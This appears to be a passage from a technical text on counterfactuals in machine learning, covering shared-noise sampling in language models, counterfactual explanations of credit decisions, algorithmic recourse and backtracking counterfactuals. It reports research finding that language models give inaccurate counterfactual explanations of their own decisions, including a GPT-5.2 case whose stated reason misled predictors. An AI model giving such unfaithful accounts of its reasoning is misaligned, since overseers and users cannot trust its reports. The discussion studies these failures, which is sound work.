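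Pona and colleagues compared this with shared Gumbel noise on two writing tasks. In one, they again steered GPT2-XL from male to female biographies. In the other, they changed the last token of a prompt taken from a Reddit comment. The table gives the share of cases in which the category that trained classifiers rated most likely for the counterfactual text differed from the original category.

| Task and model | Category | Abstract method | Shared Gumbel noise |
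|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, GPT2-XL | Profession | 4% | 40% |
| Comments, GPT2-XL | Emotion | 2% | 32% |
| Comments, Llama 3.2 1B | Emotion | 5% | 37% |

When a language model chose the categories, the abstract method still did better, but its figures rose to between 12% and 41%.

These results show that the method does what Pona and colleagues designed it to do, but not that its counterfactuals are more accurate. The method favours outputs in the original category, so it should score well on a test of whether the category stays the same. If steering a model towards women also changes the jobs it gives them, an auditor needs to see that change, and the method could hide it. In one biography, shared noise turned a journalist into a woman with a law degree, while the abstract method kept her a journalist.

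Abstractions don't remove the need for a coupling either. The model has some probability of acting cautiously in the woods and another in the jungle, but those two probabilities don't determine how often the same run would be cautious in both.

### Choosing a rule for a purpose

The right rule depends on how the answer will be used. Corvelo Benz and colleagues use shared noise to compare models. Suppose two models are identical copies, but we don't know it. If each draws its own noise, their scores on a test will differ by chance, and we need many replies to find out that they are equally good. If they share noise, they give the same replies, and the difference is exactly zero. On three standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, sharing noise led to the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. This use requires no claim about what really would have happened, because sharing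 noise leaves the expected difference in scores unchanged and only makes it easier to measure.

That reassurance doesn't extend to contests in which a judge picks the better of two replies. Two copies of the same model always tie if they share noise, but each wins some of the time if they don't. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that with more than two models, sampling with shared noise and sampling with separate noise can produce different rankings, even with unlimited data. Anyone who publishes such a ranking should therefore say whether the models shared noise.

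Shared Gumbel noise is also useful for changing a few words of a text while keeping the rest as close as possible to the original. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise this way to generate alternative versions of student writing.

If the possible outputs have a natural order, as ratings do, there is a case for sharing a single uniform number instead of Gumbel noise. Suppose A, B and C stand for low, medium and high, and the other prompt shifts probability towards the higher ratings. If the uniform number is applied to the ratings in order, a low rating becomes medium at most. With Gumbel noise, which ignores the order, a low rating becomes high with probability 1/3. Sinnott and colleagues tested such choices on artificial data with known counterfactuals. The wrong coupling made the errors three to nine times as large even when the model fitted the data equally well, and more data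 did not reduce them.

New runs are enough to forecast how a model will respond to other prompts and to estimate average effects, such as the average difference in income between the census records before and after the sex is changed.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a different system prompt would have stopped its chatbot from giving a user dangerous advice on one particular occasion. If the company recorded the random numbers and knows which sampler it used, it can rerun the conversation with the new prompt and the same numbers. The answer is then as exact as for a model that doesn't sample, but it applies only to that sampler and those numbers. To learn whether the new prompt makes such advice rarer, the company would have to run it many times with new random numbers.

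## Whether a counterfactual explanation of a decision is well defined

Many models that make decisions about people, such as typical credit-scoring models, don't choose their outputs at random. A bank that uses one can tell a rejected applicant which changes to the application would have led to a different decision. Researchers call such a statement a counterfactual explanation.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that companies give counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have been enough for the loan. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without the company having to disclose how its model works.

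### The search for the nearest input

The method looks for the input x′ that is closest to the actual input x among those for which the model f gives a chosen output y′. It does this by minimising

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the chosen output, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. Software for training neural networks can also run this search, by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input data instead. The search can get stuck at a point that is only the best in its neighbourhood, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

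For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far a typical person is from the median on feature k. A change of £5,000 therefore counts for less if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features, which are easier to read. The formula doesn't cover every feature, though. If more than half of the people in the data share one value of a yes-or-no feature, its MAD is zero, and someone has to set the scale another way.

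The method uses no causal model of the applicant's life, so it can change one number on the form and leave the rest alone. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They also point out that people can use an explanation to check their records for mistakes, and an error in one field need not come with errors in the others. They intend the explanation to describe the machine-learning model, which may be wrong about the world.

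### Lewis's nearest worlds

Wachter and colleagues take the idea of a "closest possible world" from philosophical accounts such as David Lewis's, but they work in the opposite direction. Lewis starts from a supposition, such as an income of £45,000, and asks whether the bank grants the loan in the most similar worlds where that supposition is true. Wachter and colleagues start from the bank granting the loan, search for the input most similar to the original that gives this result, and take the supposition from that input.

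*Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) makes the connection to Lewis's account exact by treating every possible input as a world and measuring similarity by the distance between inputs. For yes-or-no features, the paper proves that a counterfactual about a model is true in Lewis's sense if and only if making the stated changes, and no others, produces the stated decision.

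Lewis needs a measure of similarity because an ordinary supposition can fit many different cases. "Had your income been higher", for example, does not specify an amount. If only distance counts, the nearest case is one in which the applicant earns a penny more and the bank still refuses, so "had your income been higher, the loan would have been granted" is false. But "had your income been £45,000, with everything else on the form the same" describes exactly one input, so distance cannot affect whether a counterfactual with that supposition is true.

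### What is definite and what someone has to choose

If the model is deterministic, the claim "had the input been x′, the output would have been f(x′)" has a definite truth value, which can be checked by running the model on x′. The applicant's actual result doesn't affect the answer, because x′ replaces everything the model reads. The answer is therefore the same on Rung 2 (intervention) and Rung 3 (counterfactuals).

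Usually, many other inputs would have led to a different decision. To pick one as *the* explanation, someone has to choose a measure of distance between inputs, a set of features that may change, and a rule for ties, none of which the model determines.

Suppose a model gives one point for every $1,000 of income and eight points for every year in the current job, and an applicant is 24 points short. Another $24,000 of income would be enough, and so would three more years in the job. To decide which change is smaller, the lender needs an exchange rate between income and years. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine two lenders with different training data. One lender equates a year of employment with $5,000 of income, and the other equates it with $10,000.

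For the first lender, the extra income is 4.8 units away and the extra years are 3 units away, so the explanation is about employment. For the second, the extra income is only 2.4 units away, so the explanation is about income. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases. The answer also changes if the lenders use straight-line distance instead of adding up the changes:

| Distance | $5,000 counts as one year | $10,000 counts as one year |
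|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 3 more years | $24,000 more income |
| Straight line | $6,700 more income and 2.2 more years | $14,600 more income and 1.2 more years |

All four explanations are true. If the lender decides that length of employment can't change, all four become "$24,000 more income". If a year of employment counts as $8,000 of income, then three more years, $24,000 more income, and any mixture that just reaches the threshold, such as two more years and $8,000, all add up to the same amount.

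Wachter and colleagues found the same dependence in a real dataset. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For a white student with a GPA of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39, straight-line distance without rescaling gave a GPA of 1.5 and an LSAT score of 38.4. After rescaling, it gave a GPA of 3.0 and an LSAT score of 34. The MAD-weighted distance lowered only the LSAT score, to 34. Without rescaling, the method also produced a GPA of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another.

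### Many true explanations

Counterfactual algorithms often disagree because they build in different choices. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares ten of them on one applicant from an Australian credit dataset and finds that their explanations vary widely. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that methods disagree particularly when they optimise for different qualities, such as closeness to the original input or resemblance to realistic cases.

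Wachter and colleagues accept that a decision has many explanations, and often prefer to give people several. An applicant who can't change jobs, for example, may be able to pay off a debt. This is a good reply if the aim is to help the applicant, because a person with several options doesn't need to know which is nearest. But Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender that gives out enough explanations reveals its model, which it may want to keep secret. If it gives out only a few, it chooses which ones people see.

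### Explanations that hide a biased rule

Asher and colleagues show how a lender could exploit its power to choose which counterfactual explanation to give. A woman who earns €50,000 asks why a bank refused her a loan, and the bank replies that she would have got it if she earned €100,000. This is true, but the bank does not mention that she would also have got the loan on her actual salary if she were a man.

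They distinguish three ways in which a counterfactual explanation is incomplete. It leaves out the conditions that must stay the same, such as the applicant having no conviction for fraud. It doesn't give all the conditions under which the model would make the same decision about other people. And it may omit other changes that would have worked for this applicant, which is how the bank in the example conceals its rule.

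As a remedy, they would require a set of explanations that corrects whatever the applicant had misunderstood about the model and exposes every prejudicial factor. The bank would have to tell the woman that her salary would have been enough for a man. The requirement covers both single features and combinations of features that define a prejudicial factor. It would not catch every case of redlining, because if a model uses neighbourhood, and neighbourhood matches race only roughly, there may be no combination of the model's inputs that defines race.

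An explanation that mentions a protected characteristic can show that the model's predictions depend on it. When Wachter and colleagues restricted race to its two real values in the law school example, every explanation for a Black student changed the student's race to white, so the network's predictions depended on race. They warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

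This creates a conflict over which features may change. Explanations meant as advice can reasonably exclude race, because nobody can act on it. But an explanation that never changes race cannot show that the decision depended on it. Barocas and colleagues worry that such explanations may lead people to believe that the decision depended on things under their control.

### Nearest inputs that are not realistic

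The same search also produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. In images, the changes can be too small for people to notice. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) call counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent. They argue that a difference in what the changed features mean is why only the first seem to explain anything. An applicant understands "£15,000 more income", but a slight change to thousands of pixels has no useful description.

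Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes the two by their relation to the true label and by how close each must be to the original input. An adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual explanation can be true even if the new decision is correct. The methods for generating them still overlap a great deal. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods of both kinds are equivalent and derive limits on the distance between their results.

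A counterfactual based on an adversarial example is still true, because the model would have changed its decision. It may be useful to a developer because it exposes a weakness in the model, but someone who wants to know what normally separates one class from another learns little from it. Wachter and colleagues consider it at least as important for x′ to be a possible case as for it to be close to the original input. They thought researchers needed a better account of which images are realistic before they could rely on counterfactual explanations of image classifiers. Researchers can restrict the search to inputs that resemble real data, but they then have to decide how close the resemblance must be.

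### The assumptions behind useful advice

Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions that people make when they treat these explanations as advice:

- A change in a feature corresponds to an action. "Increase your income" could mean working longer hours, asking for a raise or changing jobs, and a new job would also reset the length of employment.
- The spread of the training data shows how features compare. For the applicant, what matters is the cost in money, time and effort, which differs from person to person.
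- The decision can be considered apart from the rest of the applicant's life. An explanation that favours a longer time in the same job is poor advice for someone who needs a new job's health insurance.
- The model is stable, has only two outcomes, and is monotonic, meaning that further movement in the recommended direction never hurts.

The last assumption can fail in several ways. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so an applicant who follows the advice may find that the threshold has moved. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have suggested treating an explanation as a promise that the lender must keep. A model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant trying to build up more years could stay too long. Loans also come with interest rates, so somebody has to choose which outcome counts as y′. A lender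 could choose the rate that earns it the most and explain only how to get a loan at that rate.

None of this makes a statement about f(x′) false. Retraining the model doesn't change what the old model would have done with another application. The assumptions are about whether the applicant can produce x′, would want to, and would benefit in the future.

A lender could give better advice if it knew more about applicants, but Barocas and colleagues note that it would have to pry into their health, families and plans. They also compare counterfactual explanations with the "principal reasons" that US credit law already requires lenders to give, usually no more than four. One method that official guidance suggests for finding these reasons is to look for the factors on which an applicant falls furthest below people who only just passed. This tends to pick out the applicant's worst weaknesses,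 whereas a counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

### Nine axioms and five kinds of explanation

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, ask what one could reasonably demand of any method. They treat an explanation as a set of feature values and state nine axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case has at least one explanation |
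| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision have the same explanations |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only values that the case has |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only values shared by every case with that decision |
| Sceptical Validity | Changing all the values in the explanation, and nothing else, always changes the decision |
| Novelty | An explanation contains only values that the case doesn't have |
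| Strong Validity | Every case with the values in the explanation gets a different decision |
| Weak Validity | Putting those values into this case changes its decision |

They prove that no method can satisfy all of them. Success is incompatible with each of these seven combinations:

- Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Feasibility and Weak Validity
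- Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

The xor function shows why the third combination fails. If both inputs are 0, the output is 0. Changing either input alone to 1 changes the output, but changing both leaves it at 0. No set of new values guarantees a different output, so a method that requires a guarantee can't give an explanation for this case.

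Their main example is a classifier that chooses an outing for a friend from the temperature and the friend's favourite activity:

| Favourite activity | Hot | Mild | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | Beach | Mountain | Cinema |
| Reading | Beach | Cinema | Cinema |
| Skiing | Beach | Cinema | Mountain |

From the axioms, Amgoud and Cooper derive five kinds of counterfactual explanation. Two are "necessary reasons", values that a case has and whose absence would change the decision:

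- A global necessary reason applies to a whole class. Every trip to the beach happens on a hot day, so without the heat the answer is never the beach.
- A local necessary reason applies to one case. For a climber on a mild day, any other temperature would rule out the mountain, although skiers go there when it is freezing.

The other three are "sufficient reasons", values whose presence would lead to a different decision:

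- A global sufficient reason rules out a class whatever the other features are. Nobody who prefers reading goes to the mountain.
- A sceptical sufficient reason gives the same guarantee but contains only values that the case doesn't already have. "Freezing and climbing" rules out the mountain, but it isn't a sceptical reason for the climber on a mild day, who already likes climbing.
- A credulous sufficient reason changes the decision in one case, with no guarantee for others. A reader on a freezing day would go to the mountain instead of the cinema if they preferred skiing, but a skier on a mild day still goes to the cinema.

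Amgoud and Cooper prove that all distance-based methods give credulous reasons, the least demanding kind. "Had your income been £45,000" therefore applies to one applicant's form and implies nothing about other people who earn £45,000. Credulous reasons have the advantage that one always exists if every feature may change. Amgoud and Cooper think people would prefer necessary reasons where they exist, because they are shorter. For example, the necessary reason "if it had not been hot" covers both mild and freezing days.

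The theorems turn a vague dispute about what makes an explanation good into a choice between precise requirements. They don't settle which distance to use, since every distance gives a method in the same family.

### How people understand these explanations

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, only 21% of which included any user test. They ran an experiment with 127 people and a simulated app that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. After each of 40 practice predictions, one group saw counterfactual explanations ("if John had drunk 3 units instead of 5"), a second saw causal ones ("because he drank 5 units"), and a third saw only the result. Everyone then made 40 more predictions without help.

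| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's decisions better than the group that saw only results, but by less than five percentage points. It was clearly more satisfied and trusting than the causal group, but not reliably more accurate. Counterfactual explanations may therefore improve people's satisfaction and trust more than their understanding. An earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe found a larger mismatch. Users of a simulated blood-sugar app reported understanding it better when they saw contrastive rules, but they predicted its advice no better than users without explanations and tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

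People also did better with features that have two values, such as sex or whether the person had eaten, than with weight or drinking time. Existing algorithms ignored this difference. The experiment doesn't help to choose a distance measure, because each explanation changed a single feature that the researchers had selected in advance.

### Language models that explain their own decisions

People can also ask a language model to explain an answer by describing a case in which it would have answered differently. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could do this. The models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. Each dataset contained every combination of the feature values, fewer than 2,000 in all, so the researchers could record a model's answer for every case and find the nearest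 case with a different answer.

When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a case that changed their answer, but it was usually much farther from the original case than necessary. OpenAI's o3 changed its answer every time, yet on heart disease it overshot the nearest possible counterfactual by an average of half the width of the dataset. When it had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it gave the largest possible house in 46% of cases. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of the explanations gave the nearest case that would change the answer.

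When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible change, the models often made changes too small to alter their answers. On the income data, the average share of explanations that changed the model's answer fell from 97% to 36%. The share that matched the nearest case rose to 14.9% across all the datasets, and no model exceeded 32% on any of them. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern on house prices under four distance measures, so the choice of measure doesn't account for the failure.

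In a separate test, o3 always identified the nearest of four cases, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain its failures either. A better clue comes from 30 reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1 70B, which compared distances correctly but described the prediction as if some other system would make it. None of the traces addressed what the model itself would answer. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

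In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models make minimal edits to film reviews and to short texts from a task of judging whether one statement follows from another. They then checked how often an edit changed the model's own answer. The table gives averages over three ways of prompting the models.

| Model family | Task | Smallest model | Largest model |
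|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B to 70B) | Film reviews | 4.2% | 89.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B to 72B) | Film reviews | 12.4% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3 (1B to 70B) | Whether a statement follows | 19.8% | 88.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B to 72B) | Whether a statement follows | 51.4% | 93.6% |

These results are compatible with the poor ones on tabular data. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" is an easy way to reverse a review's sentiment, and Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original without knowing whether a smaller edit would have worked. They also found that asking a model to first list the words behind its answer made its edits match human judgements more often. The edits were not consistently more likely to change the answer, so an explanation can look better to people without describing the model more accurately.

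A user can check whether a suggested change works by submitting the altered input in a new conversation. Checking that no smaller change would have worked is much harder, because the user would have to try every input closer to the original, and for ordinary text there are far too many to try.

Explanations in ordinary prose can still help people predict what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed other language models one of a model's answers and asked them to predict its answer to a similar case. They made the prediction first without the model's explanation and then with it. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of prediction errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, which suggests that a model has some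 information about itself that other models lack.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures since the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

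## What else changes when a feature changes

When an applicant's pay rises, other things about them often change too. The usual counterfactual explanation ignores these changes, though the applicant may read it as describing what would happen in their own life. The changes matter for recourse because they can determine whether the advice works and how much the person has to do to follow it.

### A raise that also increases savings

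In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) give the example of a bank that grants a loan if an applicant's income plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $75,000 + 5 × $25,000 = $200,000, which is $25,000 short. If only one entry on the form changes, the applicant needs an income of $100,000 (33% more) or savings of $30,000 (20% more).

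Now suppose that people save 30% of what they earn:

savings = 0.3 × income + U

The background variable U stands for everything else that affects a person's savings. An extra dollar of income adds a dollar to the score directly and another $1.50 through savings, so a raise of $10,000 is enough to close the gap. With an income of $85,000, the applicant has savings of $28,000 and a score of 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000.

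The main figures are correct, but the paper has a few small errors. It gives the raise from $75,000 to $85,000 as 14%, but it is 13.3%. Under its formula, the applicant gets the loan only if the score is above the threshold, which strictly requires an income slightly above $85,000. Karimi and colleagues estimate that adding $5,000 to savings takes about twice as much effort as the raise, where effort is the size of a change relative to the feature's range in simulated data. But the range of savings in those data is at least about 0.3 times the range of income, so the ratio should be at most about 1.7.

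An applicant who followed the original advice and raised their income to $100,000 would get the loan but earn $15,000 more than necessary. In other cases, ignoring side effects makes the advice fail. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who are told to plant at a higher altitude to improve their rice harvest. If every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1 °C, the move may not improve the predicted harvest.

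### When the nearest input works as advice

Two assumptions lie behind the use of a nearest-input explanation as advice, according to Karimi and colleagues:

1. The differences between the actual input and the nearest successful one are the smallest set of actions that will work, and carrying them out produces that input.
2. Distance matches cost, so a change that is larger by the distance measure also takes more effort.

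The first assumption holds if the features a person changes don't affect any others. In the loan example, savings don't affect any other feature, so an applicant who adds $5,000 to their savings ends up with exactly the input in the explanation. The assumption also holds if the person forces every other feature to stay the same. To earn $100,000 and still have savings of $25,000, the applicant would have to get rid of the $7,500 they would otherwise save. Keeping features the same can take money or effort that the distance measure doesn't count, so the second assumption may then fail.

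Karimi and colleagues propose searching for the set of interventions that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest input. For each set, they calculate what would happen to all of the person's features and whether the model would then grant the loan. They tested this on a German credit dataset with four features. For one rejected 32-year-old, the nearest-input method recommended waiting six years. The new method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22.

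Across 50 rejected applicants, following the nearest-input advice took 39% more effort on average when the classifier was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The new method can choose any action the old one can, so it could not have done worse. How much effort it saves depends on the causal model, whose equations the researchers estimated by linear regression.

The causal approach also distinguishes features that nobody can change from features that people can change only indirectly. For example, people cannot directly change their credit scores, but a score may rise when their income does. Advice to a loan applicant can therefore be based partly on an expected rise in credit score without listing it as a separate step.

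The do-operator misrepresents some actions. For example, do(savings = 30,000) replaces the savings equation with the constant $30,000, as if the applicant no longer put aside any income. If the applicant instead borrows $5,000 from relatives, the loan adds to their savings and the equation still applies. Karimi and colleagues therefore allow actions that add to a feature as well as actions that fix its value.

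### Why advice for one person belongs on Rung 3

To work out that this applicant would have savings of $28,000, we need their own value of U, which is $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000, or $2,500. Inferring U from the applicant's actual record is the abduction step of Pearl's recipe for counterfactuals, so the answer of $85,000 is on Rung 3.

A Rung 2 calculation gives a different answer. In the simulated data, U follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $2,500. If someone set everyone's income to $85,000, the average score would be only 212,500, and about 16% of people would get the loan. A person with average saving habits needs an income of $90,000 to get it. This applicant needs less because they save more than most people on the same income. Someone whose U is −$2,500 would need $95,000.

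The Rung 3 answer is useful only if U stays the same until the next application. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) recommends Rung 3 if the background variables mostly describe the person, and Rung 2 if they describe circumstances that may change between applications. If the extra $2,500 came from one lucky year, an income of $85,000 may not be enough next time.

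### Advice from an imperfect causal model

The calculation also needs the right savings equation, which may be impossible to identify from data. Suppose savings are 0.3 × income + U for people who earn less than $80,000, but 0.3 × income − U for everyone else. Each value of U is as likely as its negative, so savings have the same distribution at each income as before. As with the no-effect and xor models, no survey or randomised trial could distinguish this equation from the original.

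Under the new equation, however, the applicant would have savings of only $23,000 after the raise, and a score of 200,000, the same as before. A bank could reasonably dismiss the idea that thrifty people become spendthrifts as soon as they earn $80,000, but it would be relying on what it knows about people or, if U is a lasting trait, on records that follow the same people through a raise.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove the general result with a similar pair of models. Unless the features that a person changes affect no others, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations, whatever data they have. They offer two ways to give advice that will probably work:

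- Average over many possible equations. This method assumes that the background variables add bell-curve noise to an unknown function of the causes. It estimates a range of outcomes for the applicant and recommends the cheapest action that gets the loan with a margin of safety.
- Use the average effect on similar people. This method looks at people who share the features that the action can't affect. It needs no assumption about the form of the equations, but its answer is on Rung 2.

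They tested both on simulated loan applicants with seven features. The table gives the results for a logistic regression classifier, with cost as a percentage of the features' ranges.

| Basis for the advice | Rung | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 3 | 100% | 15.8 |
| One set of linear equations | 3 | 19% | 15.4 |
| One set of flexible equations | 3 | 41% | 15.6 |
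| Average over many equations | 3 | 100% | 18.0 |
| Similar people, estimated effects | 2 | 94% | 23.7 |
| Similar people, true effects | 2 | 93% | 22.0 |

Advice based on a single estimated set of equations usually failed because the recommended changes were slightly too small. The contrast was smaller for other classifiers. With a random forest, for example, advice from even the linear equations worked for 94% of applicants. Advice based on similar people required larger changes because it had to suit a whole group.

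Every method in this test had the correct causal graph, and no hidden factor affected two features at once. Real lenders can't count on either condition. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) lists hidden common causes and partly known graphs as subjects for future research, and predicts that they will make recommendations even less certain.

### Explanations that coincide when features are independent

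In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) uses an extended version of the loan example to show how much depends on the relations between features. In this version, savings equal an initial deposit plus 30% of income, and everyone with savings above $1 million rents a safety deposit box. Everyone who rents a box therefore gets a loan, but renting one would not help a rejected applicant.

Beckers distinguishes three ways in which certain feature values can be enough for a decision:

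- *Weak sufficiency*: the values guarantee the decision as long as nobody interferes with the other features.
- *Direct sufficiency*: the values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are.
- *Strong sufficiency*: the values guarantee the decision as long as nobody interferes with certain named features. It doesn't matter what happens to the rest.

An income of $50,000 and a deposit of $25,000 are weakly sufficient for the loan, because they lead to savings of $40,000 and a score of 250,000. But an applicant who hears that these two figures are enough might spend $20,000 of the savings, which would lower the score to 150,000. Savings of $45,001 are directly sufficient, since they pass the threshold at any income.

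Counterfactual explanations differ in the same way. "Had your income been $100,000" is right if savings stay the same, but if savings respond to income, the right figure is $85,000. (Both figures are a dollar too low, because Beckers requires a score above 225,000.) A third type holds some of the other features fixed and lets the rest respond, as in Halpern's definition of an actual cause.

Beckers proves that the three types of sufficiency coincide if no input feature directly causes another. So do the three types of counterfactual dependence, provided there are at least two other features, some of which can be held fixed while others respond. In the loan example, if savings did not depend on income, the applicant would need $100,000 whether we held savings fixed or left them alone. Much work on explanation assumes this kind of independence, but Beckers thinks it rarely holds.

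When features affect one another, two explanations can both be true and call for different behaviour. An applicant might get a raise to $85,000 but spend what they would have saved from it. Their score is then 210,000, and the bank turns them down again. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to name the features that nobody should interfere with. For this applicant, the explanation would be that $85,000 is enough given the initial deposit of $2,500, provided that savings keep responding to income as they have so far.

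Beckers also defines actual causes in a way that can guide action. Suppose an applicant has an income of $250,000, a deposit of $50,000 and savings of $125,000. This applicant would have got the loan at any income, because the deposit alone contributes 250,000 to the score. Without savings, however, an income of $250,000 would still be enough, but $200,000 would not. Earning $250,000 rather than $200,000 is therefore an actual cause of the approval by Beckers's definition. Knowing this would help someone who is considering taking a lower-paid job and spending their savings.

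The theorems assume a deterministic causal model that the researcher knows completely. They explain why so many types of explanation can look interchangeable in work that treats features as independent, but they don't make it easier to find out how real features depend on one another.

### Keeping the equations and changing the past

Pearl's recipe keeps a person's background variables and replaces one of the equations. A *backtracking counterfactual* keeps all the equations and changes the background variables instead. In a deterministic world, if an event had not happened, either the laws would have failed to hold for a moment or earlier conditions would have been different. Most philosophers have followed David Lewis in choosing the first option, but von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work out the second for structural causal models.

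In the firing squad example, Pearl's method implies that the prisoner would still have died if the first soldier had not fired. With backtracking, the first soldier would have held his fire only if the court had given no order and the captain no signal, so the other soldier would not have fired either and the prisoner would have lived.

For the loan applicant, the two methods agree about "had your income been $85,000". Nothing else in the model affects income, so backtracking changes the background factor behind income and has no reason to change U. Savings are $28,000 in both cases. They can disagree about "had your savings been $30,000", because savings depend on income. An intervention adds $5,000 to savings and leaves income at $75,000. Backtracking has to explain where the $5,000 came from, and more than one change to the background would do:

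| How savings come to be $30,000 | Income | U | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | $75,000 | no longer matters | 225,000 |
| Backtracking, only U changes | $75,000 | $7,500 | 225,000 |
| Backtracking, only income changes | $91,667 | $2,500 | 241,667 |
| Backtracking, both change | about $90,600 | about $2,800 | about 240,600 |

To choose among the possibilities, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution over alternative backgrounds, which usually favours those close to the actual one. The calculation again has three steps:

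1. Use the actual facts and the supposition together to work out how probable each pair of actual and alternative backgrounds is.
2. Add up the probabilities for each alternative background.
3. Run the unchanged equations on the alternative backgrounds.

The last row of the table gives the most probable result if we measure each change relative to how much that factor varies in the simulated data. Income varies much more than U, so almost all of the extra savings come from higher income.

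These answers would make poor advice, because saving more doesn't raise anyone's income. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that recourse calls for interventions, but they recommend backtracking for understanding, diagnosing or contesting a decision, where a person wants to know what would have been different if the loan had been approved. An intervention on the decision can't answer this, because it changes the decision and leaves the applicant's income and savings as they were. With the same measure of closeness as in the last row, backtracking gives an income of about $84,800 and savings of about $28,000. The nearest-input method would give either savings of $30,000 with income unchanged or an income of $100,000 with savings unchanged.

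Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge. Its answers depend only on how the background variables determine the features, not on which feature causes which. If X and Y both equal the same background variable, for example, backtracking gives the same answers whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither causes the other. For the same reason, backtracking can't reveal the effect of an action. It also doesn't avoid the problem with U in the last example, because the two savings equations fit the same data but would still imply different savings after a raise. As with nearest-input explanations, someone has to choose the measure of closeness.

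People seem to use both kinds of counterfactual. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe psychological research showing that people backtrack more when asked what would have caused the imagined event, while most don't backtrack when asked directly about its effects. *Causality Without Causal Models* shows that one can move gradually between the two kinds by choosing which variables to hold fixed. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) presents a method that looks for small changes to the background variables that would make a supposition true.

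### "Had she been a man"

It is easy to understand what it would mean for an applicant to earn $85,000, but less clear what would have to be different for her to have been a man or of another race. Some critics think that such suppositions about sex and race have no definite meaning.

The oldest objection is a motto of the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, "no causation without manipulation". According to Greiner's *Causation and Manipulation*, this means that a researcher can study the effect of something only if they can describe an intervention that would change it, even if nobody could carry it out for practical or ethical reasons. Holland later wrote that causes are "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess", a line quoted in the online text *Causes*. On this view, taking a drug can be a cause, but race cannot, because it is an attribute and not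 something that happens to a person.

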